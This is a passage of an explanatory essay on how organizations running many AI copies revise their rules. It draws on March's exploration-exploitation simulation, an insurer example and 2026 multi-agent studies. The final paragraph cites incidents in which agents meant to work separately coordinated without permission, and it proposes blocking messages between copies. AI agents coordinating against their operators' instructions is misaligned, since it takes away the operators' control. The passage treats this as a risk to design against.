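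Installing a new rule is only part of a revision, though. Suppose a rule approves a cheap roof repair that fails after six months. If writing and testing a better rule takes another month and retraining staff takes two, the whole correction takes nine months with people. Installing the rule in copies takes a day, which cuts the total to just over seven months. Copies can also speed up the writing and testing, but the repair will still take six months to fail.

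CrowdStrike had the same problem. The mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs existed for almost five months before it caused a crash, and four earlier releases of pattern files had worked as expected. The company could withdraw a file in a little over an hour, but it didn't know there was anything to fix.

### Learning the code too quickly

Fast installation might also leave an organization with fewer new ideas for improving its rules. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, examined this risk with a simulation. He distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organization already knows.

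In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or neutral. The organization also has a code, a set of official beliefs that starts out blank. Two things then happen in each period:

- Wherever a member disagrees with an official belief, the member adopts it with a certain probability, which is the member's learning rate.
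- The organization identifies the members who are right about more facts than the code is, and the code moves toward their majority view.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly, so the code can improve only by drawing on members who disagree with it. As members learn the code, their differences disappear until everyone shares the same beliefs, including some false ones, and learning stops.

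Organizations whose members learned quickly reached this point sooner and ended up knowing less. Suppose the code is wrong about one fact and ten members are right. If they learn at a rate of 0.9, on average only one still holds the correct belief after one period. At a rate of 0.1, about seven still hold it after three periods, so the organization has more time to learn from them. The code ended up most accurate when it changed quickly and the members learned slowly.

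A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, and the fast learners benefited most from it. March pointed out that people therefore have no obvious reason to choose to learn slowly.

Turnover had a similar effect. When members learned quickly, replacing some of them improved the code because the newcomers brought different beliefs, even though they knew less on average. Turnover mattered even more when the facts changed over time. The code's accuracy eventually fell to the level of chance without turnover, but stayed moderate when a tenth of the members left each period.

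### Whether March's result applies to copies

Copies are in some ways an extreme case of March's fast learners. They can adopt most of a protocol in one reading, and they begin with the same beliefs, so many copies may teach the organization little more than one could. Replacing a copy with another from the same model adds nothing new. March noted that turnover works less well when recruits' beliefs already resemble the organization's code.

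*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such early agreement among four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, which spent 104 hours training a small language model with no advice on how to do it. Within the first hour, all four were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. They later tried few alternatives and dropped those that scored lower. Zhou and colleagues consider this narrow range of ideas the clearest limit they observed. Still, the resulting model scored 67.3 on the development tests, slightly above the 66.5 of the original developer's released version. The experiment did not include a more varied team for comparison, so it doesn't show whether variety would have led to a better result.

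March's result depends on the assumption that nobody can check beliefs against reality, but an insurer can do so using appeals, repair bills and fraud investigations. It can also test a rule that none of its copies would have suggested. And it can keep old versions of the protocol, whereas in March's simulation a belief disappears once nobody holds it.

An operator can also decide which copies explore. The insurer could have 95% of its copies follow a new rule at once and use the other 5% to test alternatives, without worrying about their careers. If the alternatives cost an extra $10 per claim, testing them on 500,000 claims a year costs $5 million. A rule that saved $1 on each of the insurer's 10 million annual claims would recover that in six months. March's warning therefore applies mainly to organizations that expect disagreements among copies to improve the protocol, and much less to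 those that run experiments.

### Copies that differ on purpose

Deliberately varying the copies could supply some of the disagreement that identical copies lack, but the evidence on how to do this is mixed. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, and reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Giving the copies different amounts of randomness reduced the correlation by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Mixing two models reduced the correlation slightly further, to 0.40, but ten agents were still equivalent to only about two independent ones.

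Agents can also word the same ideas differently, which makes their output look more varied than it is. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), larger groups of agents used more varied words but did not consistently express more varied meanings. Mixing models did help in *DEI* (2026), which used AI to generate and select competing programs over many rounds. Mixed groups produced better programs than single-model groups did with the same number of requests.

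Communication can quickly erase such differences. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave optimization problems to teams running on Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. Each model was best at some of the problems. After a single round of reading each other's complete solutions, agents made more similar attempts. Exchanging solutions slightly helped teams of identical models but hurt mixed teams. The mixed teams kept their advantage when agents made proposals independently and another agent combined them or chose the best. However, much of their measured advantage came from one problem.

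For the insurer, this suggests varying how copies look for better rules while keeping the hand-off rules the same for everyone. Copies that propose revisions would work separately until all had submitted their proposals. Telling them to do so may not be enough. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews 2026 incidents in which agents meant to work separately coordinated without permission, so organizations will not always want coordination to be easy. The harness could give each copy its own files and block messages between copies until the last proposal arrived.
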